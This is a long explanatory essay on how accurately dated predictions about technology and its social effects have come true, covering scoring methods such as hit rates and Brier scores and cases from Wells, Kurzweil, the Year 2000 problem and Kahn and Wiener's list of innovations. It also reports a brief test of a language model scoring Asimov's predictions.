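# How accurate dated predictions about technology's social effects have been

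## What a dated prediction about a social effect claims

A dated prediction is a statement that something will be the case by a named year, or within a stated number of years. For well over a century people have made such predictions about new machines and their effects, from how soon cars would outnumber horses to what share of office workers automation would displace. Janna Quitney Anderson, in *The Future of the Internet I*, published by the American research organisation Pew in 2005, writes that many forecasters hope to make money, and many others think a society chooses better when it can judge the impact of a new tool in advance. Gordon and Helmer, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, give a practical reason in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They point out that governments already plan ten to fifty years ahead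 for schools, cities and weapons. Those plans depend on guesses about the distant future, even when nobody writes the guesses down.

Putting a year on a prediction lets other people check it once that year has passed. After checking enough predictions, they can calculate a hit rate, the share that came true.

### Scenarios, warnings, goals and fiction

Many statements about the future, such as scenarios, mention technology and sometimes a year without being dated predictions. The United Nations' climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached. A scenario in which the world has fifteen billion people in 2100 is therefore not mistaken if the real figure is nine billion. Writers use these terms differently, though. Gordon and Helmer used "forecasting" for mapping possible futures and "predicting"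 for naming a single one, so their forecasting is close to what the IPCC calls a scenario and says is not a forecast. Their experts still gave years, so the answers can be scored.

An undated warning makes a claim but sets no date by which to check it. A third of the experts on Gordon and Helmer's automation panel felt that social upheavals would accompany automation, while the majority thought that countermeasures would prevent the worst. Neither group gave a year, so those who expected upheavals can always reply that they are still coming.

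A goal often has a year attached, but it expresses an intention rather than a prediction. In 1956 the US government authorised and funded 41,000 miles of interstate highway, due for completion in 1969. According to Nathaniel Baum-Snow's *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (2007), builders had finished 68 percent of the 1990 mileage by 1970. That shortfall reflects construction and politics, and is only indirect evidence of anyone's foresight.

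George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has a year as its title and describes a state that watches citizens through their own screens. Orwell was not claiming that such a state would exist in 1984, so the events of that year could not prove him wrong. In *Anticipations*, H. G. Wells (1902) complained that earlier forecasts had almost always been written as fiction, and that their writers had usually been unable to resist satire. He set out to argue for his forecasts instead, and one of them shows how much a prediction about society has to get right.

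### From the device to the society

A new device changes society in several steps, which the American sociologist William Ogburn spent much of his career studying. Otis Dudley Duncan summarised Ogburn's account in a 1959 tribute, which appears on the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* page. People first apply an invention and form habits around it. Those habits cause a chain of further changes, each weaker than the last. Ogburn enjoyed speculating, for example, about how the tin can might have contributed to the falling birth rate.

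Four links are enough to sort predictions: the technology works, people adopt it, using it changes what they do, and those changes add up across society. A capability forecast predicts that a machine or method will exist and work. An adoption forecast predicts how many people or organisations will use it by a date. An effect forecast predicts what its use will change. Direct effects fall on the users themselves, while society-wide effects show up in totals such as employment or city populations, or in laws and norms.

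One author can make all three kinds of forecast within a page or two, and being right about a capability does not make the author right about its effects. In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1964) predicted that robots would exist in 2014 (capability) but would not be common (adoption). He also predicted that machines would do nearly all routine jobs better than people, and that mankind would suffer badly from boredom as a result, making psychiatry the most important medical specialty (effect).

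### The car and the suburb

The car offers a case in which every link eventually held, and in which forecasters spoke up at each one.

Around 1900 the first link was still in doubt. Wells admitted that most of the experimental motors of his day were clumsy and foul-smelling, but assumed that engineers would "very speedily" solve the problem. The evidence came over the next few years, much of it from long public drives that the historian James Flink describes in *The Car Culture*. In 1901 a tester for the Olds company drove a $650 car 820 miles from Detroit to New York over muddy roads, averaging 14 miles an hour. Two years later a doctor and his chauffeur crossed the continent in 63 days. Of the 34 cars on an 870-mile tour in 1905, 27 finished. After that, in Flink's judgment, nobody needed further proof that a car could cover long distances.

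Predictions that point the same way can differ greatly in horizon, the time between making a prediction and the date it names. In late 1900 Albert Pope, then the leading American maker of bicycles and automobiles, predicted that within ten years the large cities of the United States would have more automobiles than they then had horses. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, and he released the statement through a financial news agency. That December the Ladies' Home Journal (1900) predicted that within a hundred years automobiles would cost less than horses did and would replace every horse-drawn vehicle then known. By 1910 Americans had registered some 458,500 motor vehicles, roughly one for every 200 people. Ford's Model T, which would bring car ownership to the general public, had been on sale for two years.

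Wells was more interested in what people would do with the new vehicles. He assumed that few people would ever spend more than two hours a day commuting, so a city's radius would be the distance they could travel in an hour. That distance is about four miles on foot and six to eight with horses. At thirty miles an hour, the city could cover over 2,800 square miles, more than fifty times the area of the walking city, because area grows with the square of speed. For better-off commuters with faster transport, he allowed a radius of a hundred miles. He concluded that by 2000 a Londoner might be able to choose a suburban home almost anywhere in the country south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

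Taken literally, Wells's dated forecast claims only that a Londoner could live that far out and still get to work. He separately considered how many would choose to, weighing the appeal of gardens and countryside against that of shops, schools and theatres. He expected homes to scatter widely around a centre that stayed busy with trade and entertainment. Train timetables and driving times help test the first claim, and a census helps test the second.

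The last link is the hardest to establish even in hindsight. Between 1950 and 1990, American central cities lost 17 percent of their population within their 1950 boundaries, while the metropolitan areas around them grew by 72 percent. Comparing cities with many highways to cities with few would not show that highways were responsible, because growing areas also demanded more roads. Baum-Snow therefore used a 1947 national plan that laid out routes for trade and defence between distant places, not for local commuting. The plan gave some cities more highways simply because of their location. Across 139 metropolitan areas, he estimated that each new highway through a central city cut its population by about 18 percent, and that central cities would have grown by about 8 percent without the interstates.

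Baum-Snow estimates that highways explain about a third of the central cities' loss of population relative to their metropolitan areas, and he cites other research that points to racial preferences, crime and the desegregation of city schools. Cox, Gordon and Redfearn (2008) praised parts of the study but questioned how much anyone could reasonably learn from its findings. The highways also came long after the car. Even if a forecaster in 1901 had foreseen mass car ownership, the accuracy of a forecast about highways' effects would still have depended on a government willing, half a century later, to pay 90 percent of the cost of the roads. Wells expected private companies to build special motor roads, possibly beginning within the decade.

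### What happens when the links multiply

The price of a long chain is easy to show with invented numbers. Suppose that a device has a chance of 0.8 of working by some date. If it works, it has a chance of 0.5 of wide adoption by then, and if people adopt it widely, a chance of 0.4 of producing a particular change in society. The chance of the whole sequence is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16,

or about one in six. No single step looked hopeless, and the first looked safe. The last number covers both of the later links. It might consist of a 0.8 chance that users change their habits and a 0.5 chance that the new habits add up to something visible across society. The direct effect on users would then have a chance of 0.32, twice that of the society-wide effect.

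Each number has to be the chance of a step *given* the steps before it. An overall estimate of the chance of wide adoption already includes the risk that the device fails, so multiplying it by 0.8 would count that risk twice. The chance of the final effect rises from 0.16 to 0.2 once the device works, and to 0.4 once people have adopted it. Someone who predicted suburbs in 1930, when cars were already common, was therefore making a much safer prediction than Wells had made, even if the wording was identical.

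A date makes a prediction even harder to fulfil, because every step in the causal chain has to happen by then. In Baum-Snow's figures, the central cities lost only half a million of their nearly 45 million people during the 1950s, and their steepest fall came in the 1970s. A 1901 prediction that the car would empty city centres by 1940 could have had the mechanism right and still failed because the date was too early.

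This multiplication gives the chance that an effect arrives by one specific path, but many effects have more than one. Suppose that three independent developments could each bring about the same change, and that each has a 0.16 chance of doing so. The chance that all three fail is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.59, so the chance that the change happens is about 0.41. That figure relies on the generous assumption that the developments are independent. If all three need rising household incomes, a long depression could stop them together, and 0.41 would be too high. Even then, the effect is at least as likely as its most likely path.

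"People will leave the city centres" is a safer prediction than "people will leave the city centres because of the car", because it can come true through other causes. Wells's forecast relied on several causes, since he expected motor omnibuses and faster railways as well as private carriages to spread the city outward, and thought that better telephones and parcel deliveries would weaken the pull of the centre. Ogburn made a related argument that long-run trends seldom turn suddenly because many converging influences sustain them. On that basis he predicted that average family income in the United States, after inflation, would double between 1950 and the end of the century, a forecast that did not depend on the success of any single invention.

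### Who makes the predictions

Individual futurists are the oldest source of predictions and the most quotable. Wells and Asimov each covered transport, cities, work and much else in a single piece of writing, and no one checked their reasoning before publication. Even so, The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports a 2007 review by Paul Crabtree that found about 80 percent of the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations* at least partly right.

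Public agencies forecast because they have to prepare. *Innovation Without the Word* (2013) recounts that Ogburn directed the research for *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which the National Resources Committee, a US federal body, produced in 1937. Agencies later also took up technology assessment. The National Academies describe one common form, in which assessors start with a particular technology and explore its possible consequences.

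Expert surveys pool the judgment of many people. In a Delphi survey, experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, presented such work as a replacement for "haphazard intuitive gambles". A canvassing is a looser, opt-in survey of invited experts, and its results represent only those who replied. Pew and Elon University have run a long series of canvassings about the internet.

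Gordon and Helmer's study was an early large Delphi survey. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and ran six panels through four rounds about two months apart. Some of their items are worded carefully enough to show whether they concern a capability, its adoption or its effect. The item on the "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting hereditary defects by altering genes is a capability forecast. The item on widespread use of simple teaching machines is an adoption forecast, and the one on office automation that displaces 25 percent of the work force is an effect forecast.

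Each year the process produced is the median of the experts' answers to the question of when an event would have an even chance of having happened. These answers could also depend heavily on an item's wording. A brief item on personality-control drugs drew a median of 2050. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the experts had understood it in different ways, and rewrote it to ask about widespread and socially accepted use. The median moved to 2000, and a round later to 1983, though changes in the panel's membership make it hard to say how much of the shift came from the wording. When Gordon and Helmer then assembled a portrait of 1984 from the answers, they left out the even odds and wrote that the use of such drugs "will be widespread and widely accepted".

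## How past predictions are scored, and why scorers disagree

Each statement in Gordon and Helmer's portrait of 1984 could be compared with what the world was like that year. The survey answers behind it have to be checked differently, because an expert who gives an event an even chance has not claimed that it will happen. A scorer needs to know what happened and, ideally, how confident the forecaster was. Most old forecasters didn't state their confidence, and scorers often disagree even about what happened.

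### Hit rate, calibration and the Brier score

The hit rate is the simplest measure, but it means little without some idea of how difficult the predictions were. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) points out that anyone can be right often by making only easy forecasts, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

A base rate, the share of similar predictions or events that come true, gives some idea of how hard a prediction was. If nine in ten of the products that companies announce for the coming year go on sale, a forecaster who predicts that all of them will is right 90 percent of the time without knowing anything about them. A forecaster who picks out a third of the failures in advance, with few false alarms, has shown more skill.

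Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often their predictions come true. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50 percent confident in each one, and badly calibrated if they were 90 percent confident. Perfectly calibrated predictions can still be uninformative, such as giving each toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads.

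In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a measure that combines confidence and outcome. Let p be the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score for N predictions is the average squared gap between the two:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to an event that happens and 0.3 to one that does not:

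(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

(0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average score is 0.065, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Someone who predicts 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best, on average, by giving their honest probability. Someone who believes that an event has a 0.7 chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.3, which is worse. In the product example, a forecaster who looks up the base rate and says 90 percent every time can expect a score of 0.09. A rival who scores 0.12 would do much better than the coin-flipper, who scores 0.25, but worse than the forecaster who used only the base rate.

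Probability scoring doesn't help with predictions that state no probability, such as Asimov's that robots would not be common in 2014. If a scorer treated every such prediction as 100 percent certain, each hit would score 0 and each miss 1, so the average would be the share of predictions that failed, which can already be worked out from the hit rate. Words like "possibly" and "likely" help little, because people use them for very different degrees of confidence.

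Gordon and Helmer's medians are an exception because they come with a probability, but it is always 0.5, so each one scores 0.25 whether or not the event happened by that year. A scorer can still test the panels' calibration by checking whether about half of the events happened by their median years.

### Five obstacles to a fair score

Muehlhauser, working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. He found a few studies that reviewed large collections of old forecasts, and he commissioned another. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

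Scorers disagreed partly because some forecasts were vaguely worded. According to a 1964 forecast, a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the year it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easier to score. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high.

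Even a precise forecast can't be scored if nobody collected the right data. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and older at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the actual number, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Agencies change what they measure over the decades, so this problem tends to be worse for longer-range forecasts.

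When forecasters don't state their confidence, scorers can't measure calibration or calculate a Brier score. Without a baseline, it is also hard to tell whether the forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy. Someone would have had to create a baseline by polling ordinary educated people at the time, or by extending the existing trend in a straight line, and then compare it with the experts' forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran long forecasting studies with political experts, avoided this problem by fixing the possible answers in advance. If a country's borders can stay the same, expand or contract, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being right. No one can calculate such a chance for a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation "will have advanced further".

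Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who ran or funded the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. A forecaster who expects no check has little reason to be careful, and paying audiences may well prefer a striking prediction to a careful one.

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks dated a set of predictions with the words "no earlier than", "by", or both, and he has since scored them, as in his *predictions scorecard 2023 january 01* (2023). The phrase "no earlier than" also lets sceptics make predictions that can prove right or wrong, since a prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2019 fails if it happens in 2018.

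### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early speech recognition systems and reading machines for blind people, predicted what life would be like in 2009. He reasons from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that measures such as computing power per dollar follow predictable exponential curves. Unusually for a futurist, he later graded his predictions one by one, with evidence for each.

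Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 in one of his books. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent, the figure his admirers repeat. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie, Kurzweil had earlier that year counted 108 predictions in the same book and placed 102 of them, or 94 percent, in the top two groups.

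Kurzweil mostly used "essentially correct" to mean that a prediction would come true within a year or two. He argued that his predictions were for decades, not single years, and that his critics thought him wrong by decades or centuries. His example was his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. He wrote that if a computer passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money but Kurzweil's vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

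That is a reasonable point about whose picture of the future was better, but a poor reason to count late predictions as hits for 2009. Without them, the hit rate drops to 78 percent. Counting them also fits badly with Kurzweil's own view that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. Some of the 12 were not obviously close. He had predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, including those inside appliances, but the estimates he cited came to about 30 in the average home and 30 or more in a car.

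Outsiders gave much lower marks. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. His companion post on the method, which has the same title, says that 18 people offered to help and 9 did, each rating the statements in a different random order. They rated 42 percent as true or weakly true and 46 percent as false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited by someone else through a volunteering website, the figures were 30 and 57 percent.

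Volunteers later did the same for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, which scored worse. Thirty-four people rated 105 statements, and about half of their ratings were outright "false". They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. Those five concerned lifelike virtual presence or touch.

The lowest figure, 7 percent, comes from a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions to support the 86 percent claim. Only 4 of the 59 predictions on that list were correct under a strict rule that counts a prediction with several parts only if every part is true. But the list contains predictions for years from 1985 to 2019, taken from several books, so the 7 percent is not a rescoring of the same 147 predictions.

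| Scorer | Predictions for | Number scored | Share counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | the same book | 30% |
| Thirty-four volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% |
| Strict reading of the Wikipedia list | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% |

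### Where the scorers part

Much of the disagreement is over what a prediction's wording means rather than over the facts. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional computer chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use by 2009. Both he and Rennie cited market forecasts that such chips would make up only about 6 percent of sales by 2015, though Rennie's figure left out memory chips. Kurzweil still marked the prediction correct because the chips were already common in some products, such as image sensors. IEEE Spectrum called them a niche product.

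In other cases, scorers count different things. Kurzweil predicted that at least half of all transactions would take place online. He marked this correct because banks trade trillions of dollars in currencies every day over computer networks, and counting those trades does make the prediction safely true. It is badly wrong if only retail sales count, since online shopping made up only about 4 percent of them in the United States in 2009. Kurzweil had not said whether he meant the number of transactions or their value, or whether he meant shopping or currency trading.

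A prediction's grammar can affect its score as much as its vocabulary. Kurzweil wrote that cables "are disappearing" and that displays, printers and other components communicate by short-distance wireless. He marked this correct because he had not said that the cables would be completely gone. Someone who looked at an ordinary office desk in 2009, with a cable running to the screen, could just as easily have marked it wrong. Under Kurzweil's reading, the prediction is hard to prove wrong, because a few more wireless mice each year would satisfy it.

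The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that cars would steer themselves on "intelligent roads", mainly on long journeys, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. He counted this as one prediction and marked it wrong. Armstrong's volunteers rated it as two statements, and one volunteer reported marking the first false and the second, about local roads, true. The second required no foresight, but counting it separately raises the hit rate for the same failed forecast from 0 to 50 percent.

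Averaging can mislead in a similar way, because the share of ratings that were "true" can be mistaken for the share of predictions that were true. In the exercise for 2019, 12 percent of all the individual ratings were "true", but only 3 of the 105 statements had an average rating closer to "true" than to any other answer.

A correct prediction can still be unimpressive. In 1990 Kurzweil correctly predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases early in the next century. But as Rennie pointed out, the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers on Minitel, a state-run network. A well-informed French reader might not have found the prediction bold. Many of Kurzweil's other successes depended on the same fall in the price of computing, so they are not independent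 evidence of skill.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The second conclusion is much safer. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was well above chance, but nobody can say what the chance rate would be for such a mixed list. The volunteers, many of whom came from internet forums, may also have known less than Kurzweil about what was on sale in 2009. Still, both groups of scorers put the share of true statements below half, and they had much less reason than Kurzweil to be generous. Their results differed by 12 points, so a ten-point gap between two futurists with different scorers is probably not worth explaining.

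### A language model as scorer

Human scorers can be slow and biased, and a machine might be quicker and more consistent. Jonny Spicer tested this in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, written for Sage, a non-profit that builds forecasting tools. He built on an earlier project in which the consultancy Arb Research had spent about eight person-weeks scoring predictions by Asimov and two other science fiction writers. Spicer gave one newspaper article by Asimov to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. He asked it to pick out the predictions about technology and give each one 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong.

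Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in the article. The model found 10 of those and gave 7 of them the same score as the human scorers did. It had probably merged some of the missing predictions, such as a return to the moon, into broader ones about space. Spicer did not calculate a Brier score because he considered it inappropriate for texts of this kind.

Agreement in seven out of ten cases is weak evidence either way, because with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The model's first scores were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring them closer, which accounts for part of the agreement. The number of predictions the model found also varied from 12 to 17 between runs. Newer models are far more capable than o1 and would probably be more consistent. A better model still couldn't determine what Kurzweil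 meant by "transactions", but it could cheaply score a long list of predictions several times under different readings, which would show how much the hit rate depends on the reading.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

Scorers can disagree about a prediction even when its wording is clear and the data are complete, because people may have changed the outcome by acting on the prediction. Acting on a prediction can help make it true. The chip industry based shared plans on Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, and companies raced to beat that schedule. A warning can also turn out false because people took it seriously enough to prevent the harm.

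The Year 2000 problem is the best-known case in computing. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many programs would treat "00" as 1900. Engineers warned that payrolls, bank systems and power stations might fail. Edward Yardeni, then chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities business, put the chance of a global recession at 70 percent. The research company Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion.

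The failures that followed were scattered. The Pentagon lost the use of a ground system for its spy satellites for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Electricity and banking kept working almost everywhere, and the world economy grew strongly in 2000. Yardeni's forecast is easy to score because he gave a probability and did not make it depend on whether people repaired their computers. It was wrong, and its Brier score was 0.7², or 0.49.

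People still argue about the engineers' warnings. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent comparatively little on repairs, yet they had few serious failures. So did many schools and small businesses in countries that had spent heavily. The economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons that much of the money had been wasted. He also pointed out that many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their systems already had to handle the new dates, and there was no wave of breakdowns.

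Engineers who did the repairs reply that they found and fixed many faults that would have stopped important systems. Countries that started late could use tools and corrected software that others had paid for. Some of these countries also depended less on computers, and staff could use paper if systems failed.

The comparison between countries is good evidence against the most extreme warnings, that an unprepared society would break down within days. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened to a large American bank that left thousands of old, custom-made programs unrepaired. A warning that systems will fail unless their owners fix them can be tested only where the owners did nothing, and the owners of the most vulnerable systems had the strongest reasons to act.

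The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) instead counts a forecast as successful if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. By that standard, a warning that never comes true can be a great success. But applying the standard to the Year 2000 problem still requires knowing what would have happened without the repairs, which nobody knows. The standard also measures usefulness rather than accuracy.

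### Five verdicts and two rules

Five verdicts are enough to sort dated predictions whose year has passed:

- Right on time: what the forecaster described had come about by the named date.
- Right but late: it came about soon after the date.
- Partly right: a substantial part came true by the date, and another part did not.
- Wrong: it did not come about, or came about much too late.
- Cannot be judged: reasonable readings lead to opposite verdicts, the evidence does not exist, or people's reactions to the prediction removed the test.

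Scorers need a fixed definition of "soon", or they will stretch it for the forecasters they like. A prediction counts as right but late if it came true after its deadline by no more than a quarter of its original horizon, rounded up to whole years and capped at ten. The allowance grows with the horizon because a five-year delay matters little to a fifty-year forecast but a great deal to a five-year one. The choice of a quarter is arbitrary, but the same rule applies to every forecaster.

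In 1972, for example, a forecaster expected carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level around 2005, within the seven years allowed, so the forecast counts as right but late. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and the allowance for that prediction is three years. One critic called it "laughably wrong", but IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012, so the prediction also counts as late. His prediction of intelligent roads counts as wrong because, by his own estimate, it was about ten years off.

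A strict hit rate is the share of the predictions a scorer can judge that came true on time. The scorer should report separately how many predictions came true late and how many nobody can judge. Without the second figure, a forecaster could improve a hit rate by being vague whenever the future looked uncertain. A scorer can still judge a vague prediction if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer.

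The other rule is to score whole lists wherever they exist. Muehlhauser observed that supporters of long-range forecasting tend to cite a few predictions that look brilliant in hindsight, while skeptics cite a few embarrassing failures. Kurzweil made a similar, fair complaint about a critic who discussed eight of his predictions, five of them supposed failures, and ignored nearly all the rest. With 147 predictions to choose from, an admirer or a critic could find plenty of supporting examples without showing how often he was right.

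Richard Albright's review of one hundred technology forecasts for the year 2000 is a better model. According to Open Philanthropy, eight experts independently scored every forecast on the list. Single predictions are still useful for seeing how a forecaster went right or wrong, but only the full list can show how often the forecaster was right.

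## Predicting inventions and predicting what they do to society

A scorer can use a complete list of old predictions to measure a forecaster's hit rate and, if the list covers both machines and their consequences, to check which of the two people predicted better. Caslon Analytics' online guide *forecasting* sums up the usual view that forecasters have a poor record on specific technologies and a worse one on what those technologies lead to. If this is right, forecasts of what technology will be able to do should come true more often than forecasts of its social effects. The most direct test of this idea is fifty years old.

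### Half a century of American predictions

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions Americans made in that period about new technology and its effects against what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical changes.

The scoring was fairly generous, since a prediction from 1900 could count as a success even if it had not fully come true by the 1970s. The overall figure is therefore a better measure of whether people saw the right direction than of whether they got the timing right. Wise also found that people who expected things to stay as they were did no better or worse than people who expected change.

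"Significantly" normally means that chance alone would seldom produce such a difference, but the difference can still be small. The gaps between fields, however, were large, according to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, part of a textbook on technology forecasting. Wise sorted the predictions into 18 areas. Four of the 22 forecasts about housing were right (18 percent), compared with 14 of the 18 about new materials (78 percent). The median area scored 45 percent, and half of the areas fell between 38 and 51 percent.

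Those figures complicate the comparison between forecasts of technical capabilities and forecasts of social effects. If the forecasts of social effects are mostly in difficult fields such as housing, and the forecasts of capabilities are mostly in easier ones such as materials, social effects will look harder to predict even if forecasters predict both equally well within each field.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

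In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most admired books by professional futurists. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at RAND before he helped found the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that increasingly studied the long-term future. The book lists one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. Nearly all of them concern what technology would be able to do, so the list gives a rough measure of well-informed people's ability to predict inventions, separate from their ability to predict social effects.

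Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to score the list. As Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes, they used a five-point scale:

1. Bingo: a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. Okay: a good prediction that has come true.
3. Not yet: it might still happen.
4. Oops: just wrong.
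5. What?: as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule is stricter than it looks, because eight ratings of "Okay" average exactly 2, so a forecast with a single "Not yet" would fail unless another judge called it a "Bingo". The scale also mixes truth with boldness, since a dull prediction that came true could get no better than a 2. About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The judges differed greatly in how many they thought had come true, so another panel could easily have produced a figure several points higher or lower.

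Even so, it is far below what Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected. They wrote that for each innovation a responsible person could be found to argue that it was very likely by 2000, and added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". The obvious reading is that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. If they had given each one a probability of 0.9, and 45 came true, their Brier score would be

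0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45,

which is much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time.

They may have meant only that they agreed with 90 to 95 of the claims that something was very likely, and "very likely" could mean a chance as low as 65 percent. Even then, they would have expected at least 58 successes from the 90 claims they accepted, before counting any of the rest, so they would still have been overconfident, but less so.

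Muehlhauser thinks the harsher reading is right, because of a shorter list later in the book. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 are probabilities of about 17 to 83 percent. If Kahn and Wiener thought every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the shorter one, they must have given each of the hundred a chance above 83 percent. They may not have compared the two lists that carefully, and the odds of a few items could have overlapped. But the main list's title includes the words "very likely", which makes it hard to believe that they expected to be wrong about half the time.

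Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future". That disclaimer fits the scenarios that fill most of the book, some of which they said might be quite improbable, but it fits poorly with a list of specific innovations and a statement about how many of the estimates they accepted.

The list isn't purely technical either. One of its four best-rated items, "pervasive business use of computers", is an adoption forecast, because businesses already had computers in 1967 and the open question was how many would buy them and for what. One of the four worst-rated items, the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and other purposes, also depended on more than engineering. The explosives worked, as the United States showed when it blew a huge test crater in the Nevada desert in 1962, but people did not want canals and harbours dug that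 way.

### Why computing stands out

Accuracy varied widely by field around the average of 45 percent. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a summary of the study from Bell Labs, lists the nine fields into which Albright grouped the forecasts, among them health, materials, defence, aerospace, the environment and lifestyle. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50 percent or less in every other field. Three of the four best-rated forecasts concerned cheap worldwide communication, business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes, while two of the four worst-rated concerned human hibernation.

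Albright attributes the difference to steady trends that were already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment was becoming more capable and cheaper every year. Lower costs let more people experiment with it, which improved it and lowered costs further. Forecasters could get a good deal right by extending those trends, without foreseeing any particular machine, but they had no comparable trend to extend for hibernation.

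Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, although they could not explain why from their data. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for military forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, with information technologies scoring significantly higher than physical ones. That average may be high partly because the study gave weight to whether a forecast named a direction of research that had produced results or still looked promising, and a direction is easier to predict correctly than a finished device.

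Capability forecasts are too varied to have a single hit rate. Forecasts from the 1960s about computing had a good chance of coming true, but those about medicine or transport were more likely to fail than succeed. Anyone who claims that inventions are easier to predict than their effects therefore needs to specify which inventions.

### What people expected of the telephone

A cleaner way to study forecasts of social effects is to take a device that already works and look at what people predicted would come of it. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this for the telephone. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), which later applied his method to the early web, reports that Pool analysed 186 predictions spanning 65 years. He separated predictions about how people would use the telephone from those about how its use would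 change society, and put predictions that did both in their own category.

The people best placed to judge an invention often misjudged its uses. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight* recounts that in 1876 the president of the Western Union telegraph company turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. Elisha Gray, who came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office, had written a year earlier that the talking telegraph had no commercial value at present. Both men accepted that a machine could carry a voice but doubted that enough people would pay for it.

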